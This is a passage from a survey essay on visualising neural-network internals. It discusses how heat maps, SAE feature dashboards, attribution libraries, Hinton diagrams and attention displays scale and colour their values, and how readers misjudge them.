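The relation between score and rating was similar for bars and for the plain heat map, though ratings were about 0.4 points lower overall with bars. This is consistent with the advantage of length in the experiments on single marks, because those experiments measured how far each answer was from the true value, while Schuff and colleagues measured systematic shifts. Two displays can have the same average curve even if answers scatter more widely around one of them. It is still unknown whether bars over text reduce this scatter.

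Bars may also make the text harder to read. *The Impact of Visual Segmentation on Lexical Word Recognition* (2025) compared several graphical additions to text and concluded that marks near the words slow down recognition. Slower reading matters less to a researcher who looks up the score of one word than to one who skims a hundred snippets to work out what a feature responds to.

### Correcting the colours

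The second remedy keeps the heat map but changes its colours to cancel the predicted distortion. It uses the statistical model from the first study to predict how important a word will seem:

1. Predict the impression that the word will make, given its current colour, its length, its sentiment, the other words' colours and so on.
2. Predict the impression that the word's original score would make in a fixed reference context.
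3. If the first prediction is higher, make the word slightly paler. If it is lower, make the word slightly redder.
4. Move on to the next word, and go through the sentence again and again in smaller and smaller steps.

The procedure must be repeated because changing one word's colour alters the ranks of the others. Each prediction is an average over all 50 participants and 150 sentences of the first study. In the examples Schuff and colleagues print, the procedure removed 76% to 100% of the predicted distortion. In "many thanks 2scompany …", it weakened the colour of *thanks*, which has a strong sentiment, and strengthened the colour of the other parts.

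The correction worked much less well with real readers. Schuff and colleagues report that it removed the drift over the session, because the fitted curve for the corrected colours was flat. But the drift was not significant for the plain heat map in this study either (p = 0.26), so there may have been nothing to remove. The correction replaced the word-length effect with one of a different shape, which Schuff and colleagues call equally distorting. Sentence length, sentiment and capitalisation also significantly affected ratings of the corrected colours, but not ratings of the plain heat map.

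The corrected colours raised ratings by about 0.7 points overall, mostly for words with low scores. The reference context may partly explain this. To find a neutral context, Schuff and colleagues drew 10,001 random combinations of the possible values and chose the one with the median predicted rating. It was a word of about 25 characters near the top of the ranking, in a four-word sentence, 130 sentences into the session. Short sentences, late positions in the session and high ranks all go with higher ratings. The word is also longer than any in the data used to fit the model, which excluded words of 20 characters or more.

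Even a perfect correction would give different reds to two words with the same score, so no colour key could be right for both, and the colours would contradict any exact values the tool printed. The colours would also depend on how many sentences the reader had already seen, so a sentence would look different on a second visit.

### Interpretability researchers as readers

The participants in these text studies were all lay people. They learned that redder words had more influence, but they had no colour key and couldn't point at a word to see its score. A key and scores on pointing would probably weaken the rank effect and the drift over the session, since these seem to come from the lack of a fixed standard. A key might reduce the word-length effect less, because it shows the strength of each red but doesn't change the size of the coloured area.

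Participants also rated one word at a time, in sentences where every word had a score. Someone studying an SAE feature typically looks at many snippets, each with a few coloured words, to find what those words have in common. A shift of half a point on one word may not change their conclusion. It matters more when a researcher ranks words by importance or compares two attribution methods by eye.

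Researchers who look at heat maps every day may not drift, because they know the range of reds. But experienced map readers still misread colours in the studies by Ware and by Dasgupta and colleagues. Experts also have stronger opinions than crowdworkers about what a model ought to react to, which could make them more likely to confuse their own judgement with the model's.

There seems to be no controlled comparison of activation displays with interpretability researchers as participants, at least among preprints up to October 2026. The text studies from 2025 and 2026 don't seem to have been replicated either. Lack of interest in testing may be part of the reason. *The Evolving Duet of Two Modalities* (2026), a survey of work that combines text with visualisation, found that most papers choose a way of highlighting words without discussing why.

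In the closest study of experts, *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025), five medical experts each sorted 200 article abstracts by type of study, with help from a model. Depending on the condition, they saw the model's attention weights as background colour, as the darkness of the words, as bars under the words, or not at all. After each article, they rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the highlighted words had been.

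| Type of article | Background colour | Darkness of the word | Bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review | 2.58 | – | 1.75 |
| Broad synthesis | 2.32 | 2.12 | 1.57 |
| Randomised trial | – | 2.34 | 1.62 |
| Non-randomised trial | 2.09 | 2.03 | 1.63 |

The table gives the averages that Carvallo and colleagues report as significantly different from those for bars. The experts also rated bars as more frustrating than background colour (49 against 30 out of 100) and as requiring more effort (57 against 42). Frustration was lowest, at 28, with no highlighting.

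The rule that length is a more effective channel than colour is about how accurately people read values. Carvallo and colleagues present this result as contradicting the rule, but the study didn't measure accuracy. Reading the attention weights more precisely wouldn't have made them more helpful if they were of little use for the task, as the low ratings suggest. Preference also didn't match accuracy for tooltips and rainbow maps. With five participants, one person's dislike of bars can change an average considerably.

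Other recent user studies of explanations don't compare displays. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, recruited 800 crowdworkers to evaluate seven ways of calculating saliency scores for text. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) is closer to what interpretability researchers do, but uses images instead of text. Its 21 initial participants looked at five images that strongly activated an SAE feature, with activation scores drawn on top, and tried to name what the feature responds to. The researchers had reduced the scores from a scale of 0 to 10 to low, medium and high to make this easier, but participants still took 25 minutes on average to do two features.

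## How tools colour activations and attributions

The readers in the text experiments saw scores that already ran from 0 to 1. A real tool starts with raw numbers, and its designer has to decide which number gets the full colour. Andrej Karpathy did not have to make this decision in his essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), an influential early example of coloured text. He coloured each character by the output of one unit, from blue for low to green for high. The network kept these outputs between −1 and 1, so one fixed scale suited every unit and text. SAE feature activations have no upper limit, so the designer has to choose where the colour scale ends.

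### Scaling by the dataset or by the passage

Suppose a feature's activation reaches 40 somewhere in a large dataset but never exceeds 4 in the passage on screen. The tool can divide the activations by either maximum.

| Activation | Share of full colour, dataset scale | Share of full colour, passage scale |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The dataset scale shows how strong the feature is in this passage compared with its strongest known response, but it makes the passage look almost blank. On the white-to-red ramp, the strongest token has an L* of 93, against 100 for white. By Szafir's thresholds, which she didn't test on colours this pale, that token is 1.8 noticeable steps from white, and the token with an activation of 2 is 0.9 steps from white. About half of readers would miss the second token, and many would conclude that the feature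 is inactive.

The passage scale is better for finding where in the passage the feature responds most. Its drawback, as in the Golden Gate example, is that weak responses, which often mean something else, look like strong ones. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, give examples from SAEfarer, their tool for studying models that classify text. One feature of a news classifier has its highest activations on nuclear weapons, but activations between 1.58 and 2.02 occur on words like *troops* and *threat* in stories about international conflict. Another feature, whose scale goes up to about 8, responds most strongly to the Space Shuttle, but it also responds to *shuttled* in a sentence that has nothing to do with space, with an activation between 1.94 and 2.82. On a passage scale, *shuttled* could be as red as the Space Shuttle.

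*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* similarly objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature", arguing that most of the text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. This is hard to notice on either scale, because the passage scale makes the irrelevant activations look important and the dataset scale makes them nearly invisible. To solve this, SAEfarer lets the reader choose a range of activations from a menu, so that the examples on the screen are all weak or all strong.

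The same choice affects displays for machine readers. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) turns a detector of AI-written text into a classifier whose features have descriptions in plain English. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, writes these descriptions from short snippets. Double angle brackets, rather than colours, mark every token in the snippets whose activation is more than 10% of the feature's maximum over the whole dataset. In the example above, the strongest token is at exactly 10%, so the passage would have no brackets.

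Brackets mark where a feature activates but not how strongly, so Dugan and colleagues sort the snippets into groups by the strongest activation in each document, with a separate group for documents where the feature is off. A display for people could similarly use a passage scale for the colours and sort the passages under headings that give their range of activations.

### What counts as the maximum

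A dataset maximum depends on the sample it comes from. In April 2026, one dashboard on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, used 16,384 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens. Another Neuronpedia dashboard from the same month gave an activation density of 0.007%, which is the share of tokens on which the feature was active. In a sample of 2.1 million tokens, such a feature would be active on only about 150, and its maximum would be the largest of those 150 values. Adding texts to the sample can raise the maximum but can't lower it. If one new text raised it from 40 to 80, every old highlight would drop to half its strength, even though the feature and the old texts hadn't changed.

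Text typed in by the reader causes a similar problem. SAEfarer has a box for testing a feature on new text, and Neuronpedia offered live testing as of June 2026. If the new text produces an activation of 50 when the dataset maximum is 40, a tool can clip the value, so 50 looks the same as 40, or rescale the new text, so its colours no longer match those of the examples beside it. Printing the value next to the text would at least let the reader see that it is outside the known range.

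When a tool shows several features together, its designer must also choose whether they share a scale. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) provides one display for browsing features one by one and another that shows every feature active on each token of 25 texts. In the second, readers will naturally compare features, and dividing each feature's activation by that feature's own maximum can reverse the comparison. Suppose feature A has an activation of 4 on a token, out of a maximum of 40, and feature B has an activation of 1, which is its maximum. A then gets 10% of full colour and B gets 100%, even though A's activation is larger.

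However, the SAE rebuilds the model's activations as

x ≈ b + f_A d_A + f_B d_B + …,

where b is a constant, f_A and f_B are the two features' activations, and d_A and d_B are their directions. In the SAEs that Bricken and colleagues trained, all directions have a length of 1. Feature A therefore adds a vector of length 4 and B adds one of length 1, so the feature with the paler colour contributes four times as much. Separate scales are useful for seeing which feature is closest to its own maximum, but a reader who wants to know what the token's representation consists of needs a common one.

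### What SAE dashboards draw

Many dashboards follow Anthropic's 2023 design. Callum McDougall wrote sae-vis to reproduce it, and SAEDashboard, an open-source program for making dashboards in bulk, adapts sae-vis. Kerrigan and colleagues name Anthropic's display as a major influence on SAEfarer.

Anthropic's displays use colour behind the text to mark a feature's activation. In its public summary of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic explains that orange marks the words or parts of words on which the feature is active. This is enough for someone who only wants to know where the feature is active, but it doesn't specify whether a pale orange means 10% or 50% of the maximum.

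The stylesheet for feature examples on Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, also has a style for groups of examples that cover different quantiles of activation, much like the groups in the text detector. It sets the text in a monospaced font, so longer words get a larger area of colour, as they did in the experiments by Schuff and colleagues. It reduces repeated examples to 20% opacity and puts a small symbol in front of them.

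Fading repeated examples makes new ones easier to notice, but it also fades any highlights inside the repeats. If a stronger orange means a higher activation, a token with the maximum activation in a faded example will look like one at about a fifth of the maximum. The symbol marks the example as a repeat, but readers could still misjudge its activations. Using a grey bar beside the repeated text instead of fading it would avoid this problem by leaving the highlights unchanged.

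SAEfarer draws a coloured line under each active token instead of filling the background. Its colour key has numerical values and starts at "> 0", so a token has a line only if the feature is active. This separates a weak activation from none more clearly than a pale background does, if the palest line is visible. The words are also easy to read because they stay on a white background. Word length probably still has an effect, though, because a longer word can have a longer line.

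Kerrigan and colleagues tested SAEfarer with five PhD students, who gave it an average usability score of 79 out of 100. The students explored a model for 30 minutes, but the researchers didn't measure how accurately they read activations from the lines. The students complained mainly about missing text, since SAEfarer shows only a few tokens around the one with the strongest activation. When a reader copies such a snippet into the test box, the activations may change without the rest of the text. Tian and colleagues also found that many features stop responding to their own examples when only ten tokens remain on each side.

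A highlight therefore depends on the whole text, even when the reader sees only a snippet. It marks where the feature is active but not which other words made it active. Dugan and colleagues describe a hypothetical feature that responds to *Tom* only after *Hello*. If all the examples contain both words, the model that writes the descriptions may mention *Tom* but miss the condition. The brackets make this mistake more likely because they surround only *Tom*, and colouring only *Tom* would have the same effect on a human reader.

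A histogram in sae-vis may be the best way to get an exact value without losing the context. According to the tool's 2024 documentation, pointing at a token can add a line to a histogram. If the histogram covers the feature's activations across the dataset, the line shows how unusual this activation is, so the colours can use the passage scale. Like a tooltip, this works for only one token at a time.

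SAEfarer also shows how activation strength relates to the classifier's output. It sorts texts into bins by their highest activation and draws a heat map of the classifier's average probability for each topic in each bin. For a feature that responds to sports statistics, the probability of *Sports* is high in every bin, so even weak activations are associated with that prediction. Highlighted snippets wouldn't show this. But SAEfarer's feature rankings count all activations above zero equally, which Kerrigan and colleagues list as a limitation.

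### Zero and negative values

If a feature can be negative, a tool needs either a second colour or a separate place for the negative values. One dashboard from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, prints every token's activation with its sign, such as +0.0158 or −0.128, though it writes the values in scientific notation. Another Apollo Research dashboard lists the highest and lowest activations separately, which suits a feature whose negative values have their own meaning. But on that page the minimum was −0.000, so the list of lowest activations apparently contained texts where the feature was off. A reader who expects every list to have a theme might see one that isn't there.

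The text detector also keeps the sign, but as a number. Dugan and colleagues report how much each feature changes the detector's raw score, with positive values pointing towards AI and negative ones towards a human writer. For peer reviews, the feature for the word *thorough* has a value of +0.993, and the feature for *I* at the start of a sentence or after punctuation has a value of −0.919. A reader can see immediately from these numbers that the two effects are opposite and almost equal in size, but might miss this if they were shown in a red and a blue of unequal lightness.

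Highlights occasionally mark tokens where a feature is off. One figure in the study by Tian and colleagues shows a feature's activations on real texts next to texts written by a language model. In the model-written texts, highlights mark tokens that should have activated the feature but didn't. This makes sense in a study of missed activations, but a reader who skips the caption will think the feature was active on those tokens.

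Designers of tools for data other than text also have to decide how zero should look. Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, studied a network that plans short routes through a set of points. To see what an SAE feature responds to, they draw ten maps of 100 points on top of one another, with dark points for zero and bright ones for high activations. This shows at a glance whether a feature activates mostly on points at the edge or in a cluster. But the inactive points take up space and can cover active ones. Using a dark colour for zero also goes against most people's expectation that darker means more, unless the bright points look more opaque against the background. Drawing inactive points as faint outlines might solve both problems.

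### Four ways to handle an outlier

Scaling by the dataset maximum or the passage maximum fails if one value is far larger than the rest. Suppose a passage of 200 tokens has one activation of 1,000 and the others lie between 0 and 20, with a 99th percentile of 20. The table gives the share of full colour under four kinds of scaling. The logarithmic column uses log(1 + v)/log(1 + 1,000) because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

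| Activation v | Linear | Square root | Logarithmic | Linear, clipped at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 6% | 23% | 20% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 35% | 50% |
| 20 | 2% | 14% | 44% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As with the LLaMA2-7B activations, the linear scale shows only the outlier, while clipping separates the ordinary activations but gives 20 and 1,000 the same colour. This is a serious problem if the researcher is looking for the outlier, but it helps if the outlier is the start-of-text marker, whose activation is extreme in every sentence.

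The square root is a compromise that isn't very good for either task here. It leaves every ordinary activation in the palest seventh of the scale. It works better when the largest value is perhaps ten or twenty times the typical one. In the example with maxima of 40 and 4, it raises the strongest token in the passage from 10% to 32% of full colour.

A logarithmic scale keeps every activation visible and the outlier distinct, but readers can't judge ratios by eye. If the maximum is 1,000, an activation of 10 gets about a third of full colour although it is a hundredth of the maximum. Weak activations also get much more colour than on a linear scale, which can make a feature look less specific.

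The 1 inside the logarithm also makes the colours depend on the units. If another SAE produced the same activations divided by 100, the outlier would be 10 and the value that used to be 20 would be 0.2. Its colour would be log(1.2)/log(11), or 8% of full colour instead of 44%. The other three scales would give the same picture for both SAEs. A tool that uses log(1 + v) for several SAEs or layers should therefore first divide the values by a typical value, such as the median of the nonzero activations.

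For signed values, a tool can apply the square root or logarithm to the magnitude and then restore the sign. With any nonlinear scale, the colour key needs raw values marked at uneven intervals, or readers will assume that half the colour intensity means half the activation. A tool that clips values should also mark the clipped tokens. An outline works well because it doesn't change the colour, and the tool can print the exact value beside the token.

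### Words that raise or lower the output

Widely used libraries for attribution scores have defaults for these decisions, so many users never make them. SHAP is a library that computes and draws SHAP values, the scores that Jacovi and colleagues showed to some of their participants. As of 2024, its text plot puts red behind words that raise the model's output and blue behind words that lower it, and the background is transparent where the score is zero. Clicking a word shows its exact value. The plot can also join neighbouring words that act together into a single-coloured span, which is close to the alternative that Jacovi and colleagues recommend.

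The plot gives full colour to the largest magnitude among all the texts the user passes in one call. Suppose the strongest word in one review has a value of 0.4 and the strongest in another has 0.04. If the user plots the reviews separately, both words get full colour. If the user plots them together, the second word gets 10% of full colour. The scale is therefore a passage scale or something closer to a dataset scale, depending on how the user calls the plot, and two screenshots from the same program may not be comparable. Users can fix the scale by setting the maximum.

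Captum's text display uses a fixed colour scale, in which a score of 1 gets the full colour and anything beyond it looks the same. Users have to scale their scores to fit this range first. Captum's tutorials divide each score by the square root of the sum of all the squared scores. If n words have equal scores, each then gets 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four words and 0.1 for a hundred. Long texts in which many words matter therefore look paler than short ones, however large the raw scores are.

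Captum 0.7 (2023) shows positive scores in green and negative scores in red, and the two colours are not equally dark either. The colour formula in its code gives a score of +1 a lightness (L*) of about 78 and a score of −1 about 55. On a white page, a word scored −1 is about 45 units darker than the background, while a word scored +1 is only about 22 darker. A reader who judges by lightness will think that the negative words matter more. For many readers with colour-vision deficiencies, lightness may be the main difference they can see.

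### From photographs to heat maps

Pictures have tens of thousands of scores instead of a few dozen, so the reader relies entirely on the overall pattern. The best-known image display comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2017), who introduced the method in *Grad-CAM*. It works on the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, which holds a few hundred coarse maps A_k, each responding to different patterns:

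1. For each map, calculate how strongly the score of the chosen class, such as "dog", responds to a change in it, averaged over all positions. Call this average α_k.
2. Add up the maps, weighted by α_k.
3. Replace all negative values with zero, which gives max(0, Σ α_k A_k).
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the photograph and lay it over the picture in colour.

Step 3 removes the evidence against the class before anyone chooses a colormap. In a photograph of a dog beside a cat, the cat may lower the score for "dog", but in the finished picture it looks the same as an irrelevant patch of wall.

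Step 4 makes the result look more precise than it is. In VGG-16, a common test network, the coarse map has 14 by 14 cells for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so one value covers 16 by 16 pixels. The smooth outlines in the overlay come from interpolating between these cells. Bands of rainbow colour make the outlines look even sharper.

Jet is the usual colour map for these overlays, and as of 2024 it was still the default in pytorch-grad-cam, a popular implementation. Jet shows zero as dark blue, so areas that score zero are coloured as strongly as areas that score high. By default, the program blends the colours equally with the photograph, so the same dark blue looks pale over snow and almost black over a dark coat, and a colour key can't match both. A single colour whose opacity increases with the score would leave areas that score zero unchanged, although elsewhere it would still mix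 with the photograph.

The program also shifts and rescales each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This works like the passage scale, so every photograph gets a red spot, even one in which the network found almost no evidence for the class. Tools for SAEs on images also need either a separate scale for each image or one shared scale. saev, a library for training such SAEs, finds the image patches that activate a feature most and draws a heat map of the activations over each image. If each image were scaled to its own maximum, a patch that barely activates the feature could look as important as the strongest patch in the collection.

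### Absolute values and percentiles

Another family of methods scores each pixel by how much the output would respond to a small change in that pixel. *SmoothGrad* by Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gives the most explicit early advice on drawing these scores. The paper discusses colour as well as its method, which reduces noise by averaging the scores over many copies of an image with random noise added.

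Smilkov and colleagues think that whether to keep the sign of a pixel's score depends on the images. Handwritten digits in a standard dataset are always white on black, so a positive score consistently means that a lighter pixel would help. In photographs, a ball may be lighter or darker than its background, so the sign can change without saying much about the ball. They found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for photographs.

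They also recommend clipping the scores, because a few pixels score much higher than the rest and, without a limit, the map can be almost entirely black. In their experience, clipping at the 99th percentile was enough. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, this gives about 500 pixels the full colour.

Current libraries' defaults still resemble this advice but differ in the details. The table describes SHAP and pytorch-grad-cam as of 2024 and Captum as of version 0.7.

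| Image display | Colours | Sign | Value that gets full colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Blue, transparent, red | Kept | 99.9th percentile of the magnitudes |
| Captum | White to blue | Removed by taking absolute values | Depends on the total attribution |
| pytorch-grad-cam | Jet | Negative values usually already set to zero | The image's maximum |

SHAP's limit gives only about 50 pixels of such an image the full colour, a tenth as many as SmoothGrad's. Captum sorts the magnitudes from smallest to largest, adds them up, and finds the pixel at which the running total reaches 98% of the sum. That pixel and any with larger magnitudes get the full colour. The 2% shown in the settings is therefore a share of the total attribution, not of the pixels.

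The difference between Captum's rule and a percentile of the pixels matters most when there is a single extreme outlier. Suppose one pixel accounts for 5% of the total attribution. Captum adds this pixel last, which takes the running total from 95% to 100%, past the 98% threshold. The outlier then sets the scale and Captum clips nothing, so the rest of the map may be nearly blank. A percentile of the pixels would have clipped this outlier. Captum's rule works better when the high scores are spread over many pixels, because the number of pixels it clips depends on how concentrated the attribution is.

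### When the display changes the comparison

Papers often show maps from several attribution methods side by side for comparison. The comparison depends on the display as well as the methods. For example, plotting absolute values can make two unrelated maps look identical.

Some methods multiply each pixel's sensitivity g by its brightness x. Suppose two such methods are applied to a white digit on a black background, with x = 1 on the digit and x = 0 elsewhere, and each gives every pixel a random, independent g of +1 or −1. On the digit, their scores agree about half of the time, and the correlation between the two signed maps is close to zero. But for both methods the absolute value |g · x| is 1 on the digit and 0 elsewhere, so the two absolute maps are identical. Both show a perfect digit, whose shape comes from the image rather than from anything the network has learned.

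Real sensitivities also vary in magnitude, so real maps won't match perfectly, but the effect still matters for tests of attribution methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. If a method explains what the network has learned, its map should change greatly. Some methods, such as guided backpropagation, gave maps that hardly changed, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that judging maps only by eye can be misleading. They calculated rank correlations both with and without absolute values, which is good practice because the results can differ.

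Scaling can also make similar maps look different. The table shows invented scores from two methods for five words. The methods agree on every word except the last, and each has its own scale, as it would if a researcher plotted them separately.

| Word | Score, method A | Score, method B | Colour, A | Colour, B | Colour, B clipped at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *superb* | 4 | 4 | 100% | 10% | 100% |
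| *acting* | 3 | 3 | 75% | 7.5% | 75% |
| *and* | 2 | 2 | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| *music* | 1 | 1 | 25% | 2.5% | 25% |
| full stop | 0 | 40 | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With linear scaling, the two methods seem to disagree about the whole sentence, when they actually disagree only about the full stop. Clipping shows this correctly, but the reader can't see that B gives the full stop ten times the score of *superb*.

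Separate scales can also hide a difference in the size of the scores. If method C gave every word a tenth of method A's score, the coloured sentences would be identical. Separate scales are reasonable for checking only whether the methods rank the words alike, and some methods have no common unit. But two SHAP explanations of the same model's output need a shared scale, with the same limit and the same treatment of negative values, because a tenth of the score means a tenth of the effect. A rank correlation or a scatterplot of the two sets of scores would be better evidence that the methods agree, since neither depends on the colours.

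## How tools draw weights, attention and circuits

An activation belongs to one token or unit, so a tool can show the activation by colouring it. A connection weight belongs to a pair of units, and an attention weight to a pair of tokens, so designers either give each pair a cell in a grid or draw a line between the two. Researchers were using both designs in the 1980s.

### Hinton diagrams

The best-known grid of this kind is the Hinton diagram, named after Geoffrey Hinton. He and Terrence Sejnowski used an early one in their chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). Their network received two rows of eight on–off inputs. The second row repeated the first, either in place or shifted one position left or right, and the network had to learn to tell which.

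The diagram has a block for each of the network's 24 hidden units, which lie between the inputs and the outputs. Each block contains 20 rectangles: 16 for the weights to the inputs, three for the weights to the outputs and one for the unit's threshold. White means positive, black means negative, and a larger rectangle means a larger magnitude. The input weights are in two rows, matching the two rows of inputs.

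It is much easier to see what a unit detects in this layout than in a list of 480 numbers. One unit responds most strongly when the fourth input in the first row and the fifth in the second are on, and its output weights push the output towards "shifted right". Several others have two large black rectangles, one above the other, with smaller white ones on each side, so they detect when there is no shift. Five units seem to do very little.

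Later experiments support the design for this purpose. In tests by Lee and colleagues, area was the best channel for spotting an odd mark at a glance. Showing the sign in black and white also seems to interfere little with judging area. When the luminance of a square varied at random, the typical error in judging its area rose only from 19 to about 20 points, not a significant change. Current versions usually put the squares on mid-grey, which is 46 units of L* from white and 54 from black, so the two signs stand out almost equally, unlike the green and red in Captum's text display.

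### Bond diagrams

Wejchert and Tesauro (1989), in *Neural Network Visualization*, objected that data in a Hinton diagram may be only indirectly related to the structure of the network. A reader following a signal from an input through a hidden unit to an output has to find the right cells in the right block. Their bond diagram instead draws the weights on the network's own layout. Each unit is a disc whose area is proportional to its threshold. Bonds, drawn as triangles or lines, point from the disc towards the units it connects to, and the length of each bond shows the magnitude of the weight. Positive bonds are red and negative ones are blue.

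One of their networks, with six inputs and two hidden units, learned to recognise whether a row of on–off inputs was symmetric about its centre. Its bond diagram shows that the outermost pair of inputs has the most influence on the decision and the inner pairs have less. A reader can see this immediately because the diagram keeps the inputs in their real order.

It should also be easier to read numbers from bonds than from squares, since people estimate length better than area. Bonds point in many directions, which may not make them harder to read. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, people misjudged a line's length by about 11 points whether or not its tilt varied at random.

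The main drawback is the space bonds need. A bond longer than the gap between two units would run into the next unit, and hundreds of bonds would hide the unit they connect to. Wejchert and Tesauro wrote that networks with thousands of units would need other techniques.

Hinton diagrams remain usable for slightly larger matrices. As of April 2026, RDocumentation's page for the R package *gghinton* recommends heat maps for matrices larger than about 50 by 50. The 48-million-weight matrix in the first section would fill more than 19,000 diagrams of that size.

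### A weight at half the maximum

A Hinton diagram can make either the area or the side length of a square proportional to the weight. A weight at half the maximum gets a square with half the maximum area if area is proportional, but a quarter of it if side length is. Hinton and Sejnowski mention only "size" in their caption, which could mean either.

If people perceive area with the exponent of 0.424 that Lee and colleagues measured in 2026, a square with half the maximum area will look about 0.75 times as large as the full square (0.5^0.424), and one with half the maximum side will look about 0.56 times as large (0.25^0.424), so scaling the side is clearly better. To look exactly half as large, the square would need 44% of the full side.

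The true value in every row of this table is 0.5. Other exponents lead to a different choice. For example, the University of Washington slides give an exponent of 0.87 for map symbols, from Flannery's 1971 work.

| Exponent for area | Read as, if area is proportional | Read as, if side is proportional |
|---|---|---|
| 0.424 (Lee and colleagues) | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 (Stevens) | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.87 (Flannery) | 0.55 | 0.30 |

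The side rule and the area rule are equally inaccurate at an exponent of about 0.69. The side rule is better for lower exponents and the area rule for higher ones. Lecture slides from the University of Auckland give 0.6 to 0.9 as the typical range for area, so the area rule is better over most of that range.

Plotting code uses the area rule. Matplotlib's documentation example, *Hinton diagrams*, makes each square's side proportional to the square root of the weight, as do gghinton and the older SciPy recipe behind the Matplotlib example, *Hinton diagrams with matplotlib*. The justification given on the gghinton page is that people compare areas accurately and at a glance. Lee and colleagues' results support the claim about speed but not the one about accuracy.

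The new exponent comes from single squares that people could compare with a frame, so it would be premature to change the code because of it. In a Hinton diagram, readers can compare a square with the largest square, with its neighbours, or with the space between the centres of two cells, and these comparisons can give different answers. Matplotlib's example rounds the maximum up to a power of two, so if the largest weight is 4.1, the scale ends at 8 and the largest square has only about half of the full area.

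The hundreds of marks in a Hinton diagram may matter too, because McColeman and colleagues found that the ranking of visual channels changed with the number of marks.

The area rule also keeps more small weights visible, an advantage that doesn't depend on any exponent. If the largest square is 20 pixels wide, a weight at 1% of the maximum gets a small but visible square 2 pixels wide under the area rule. Under the side rule, its square would be 0.2 pixels wide, which is too small to see.

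Comparisons between diagrams depend more on the scale than on the exponent. By default, gghinton scales each panel to its own maximum, but an option gives all panels a common scale.

### Attention as a matrix or as lines

In an attention matrix, each row represents a token the model is processing, each column represents a token it can attend to, and the colour of each cell shows the attention weight. BertViz, an open-source tool, draws lines instead. Its main view shows the text twice, in two columns, and joins each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. According to *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019), the colour of a line identifies the attention head and the "line weight" reflects the attention score.

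For a short sentence, attention weights are easier to follow as lines between words than as cells in a matrix, where the reader has to look up a row label and a column label. A matrix is clearer for longer texts. For a text of 100 tokens, one head of a language model has 5,050 attention weights. A matrix with cells 4 pixels wide fits them into a square of 400 by 400 pixels without any overlap, while many of the 5,050 lines would cross one another.

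"Line weight" can mean thickness or opacity, which cause different problems where lines cross. Two lines of the same colour at 50% opacity produce a spot at 75% where they overlap, so a crossing can look like a strong link. Opaque lines of different widths avoid this, but a thick line hides the thin ones under it. For very small weights, thickness and opacity look nearly the same. If a weight of 1 gets a line 10 pixels wide, a weight of 0.002 gets a line 0.02 pixels wide, which graphics software typically draws as one pixel wide and very faint.

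When opacity shows the weight, colouring lines by head can also mislead readers about which of two heads attends more strongly. On a white page, a yellow line at full opacity has less contrast than a dark blue one at half opacity. BertViz lets readers select a single head, so they don't have to compare colours. Its documentation describes its model view as a bird's-eye view of all layers and heads. Each head is drawn too small there for readers to estimate single weights, but they can notice when all its lines lead to the same place.

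### When the first token takes most of the attention

That place is often the first token. Suppose a head gives it 0.8 and 99 other tokens share the remaining 0.2 equally, about 0.002 each. On a linear scale with 256 colours from 0 to 1, each step covers about 0.004, so 0.002 is roughly half a step. Depending on how the tool rounds, the 99 tokens get either the colour for zero or the next one, and nobody could tell those two colours apart.

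In practice the 99 shares are unequal. Suppose one token gets 0.02 and the other 98 get about 0.0018 each. A useful picture should make that token stand out, since it gets about ten times as much attention as each of the others. The table shows how much of the full colour each token gets under four treatments.

| Treatment | First token (0.8) | Strong token (0.02) | Others (0.0018) |
|---|---|---|---|
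| Linear from 0 to 1 | 80% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Divided by the row's maximum | 100% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Logarithmic from 0.001 to 1 | 97% | 43% | 9% |
| First token left out, divided by the next largest | – | 100% | 9% |

Rescaling by the row's maximum achieves almost nothing, because the first token is the maximum.

The logarithmic scale makes the strong token visible and keeps the first token in the picture. It also has a natural meaning for attention. A head calculates a score s for each token, raises e to the power of each score, and divides by the total to get the attention weights α. For two tokens j and k in the same row, therefore,

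log α_j − log α_k = s_j − s_k.

Equal steps in colour then correspond to equal differences in the scores that the head calculated. However, the strong token gets almost half as much colour as the first token, even though it has only 1/40 of the weight.

A logarithmic scale also needs a lower limit. A limit of 0.001 works for 100 tokens, but in a text of 1,000 tokens it would leave most of them blank. Using log(1 + v) avoids the problem for activations, but it doesn't help with attention weights, which are so small compared with 1 that the result is almost linear. The strong token would get only 3% of the full colour.

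Leaving out the first token gives the clearest view of the rest. This is reasonable because Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that attention to the first token is a poor guide to how much that token contributes. But leaving it out can make very different rows look the same. If another head gives the first token 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 in the same proportions, its row will have the same colours, even though the other tokens get a twentieth of the attention.

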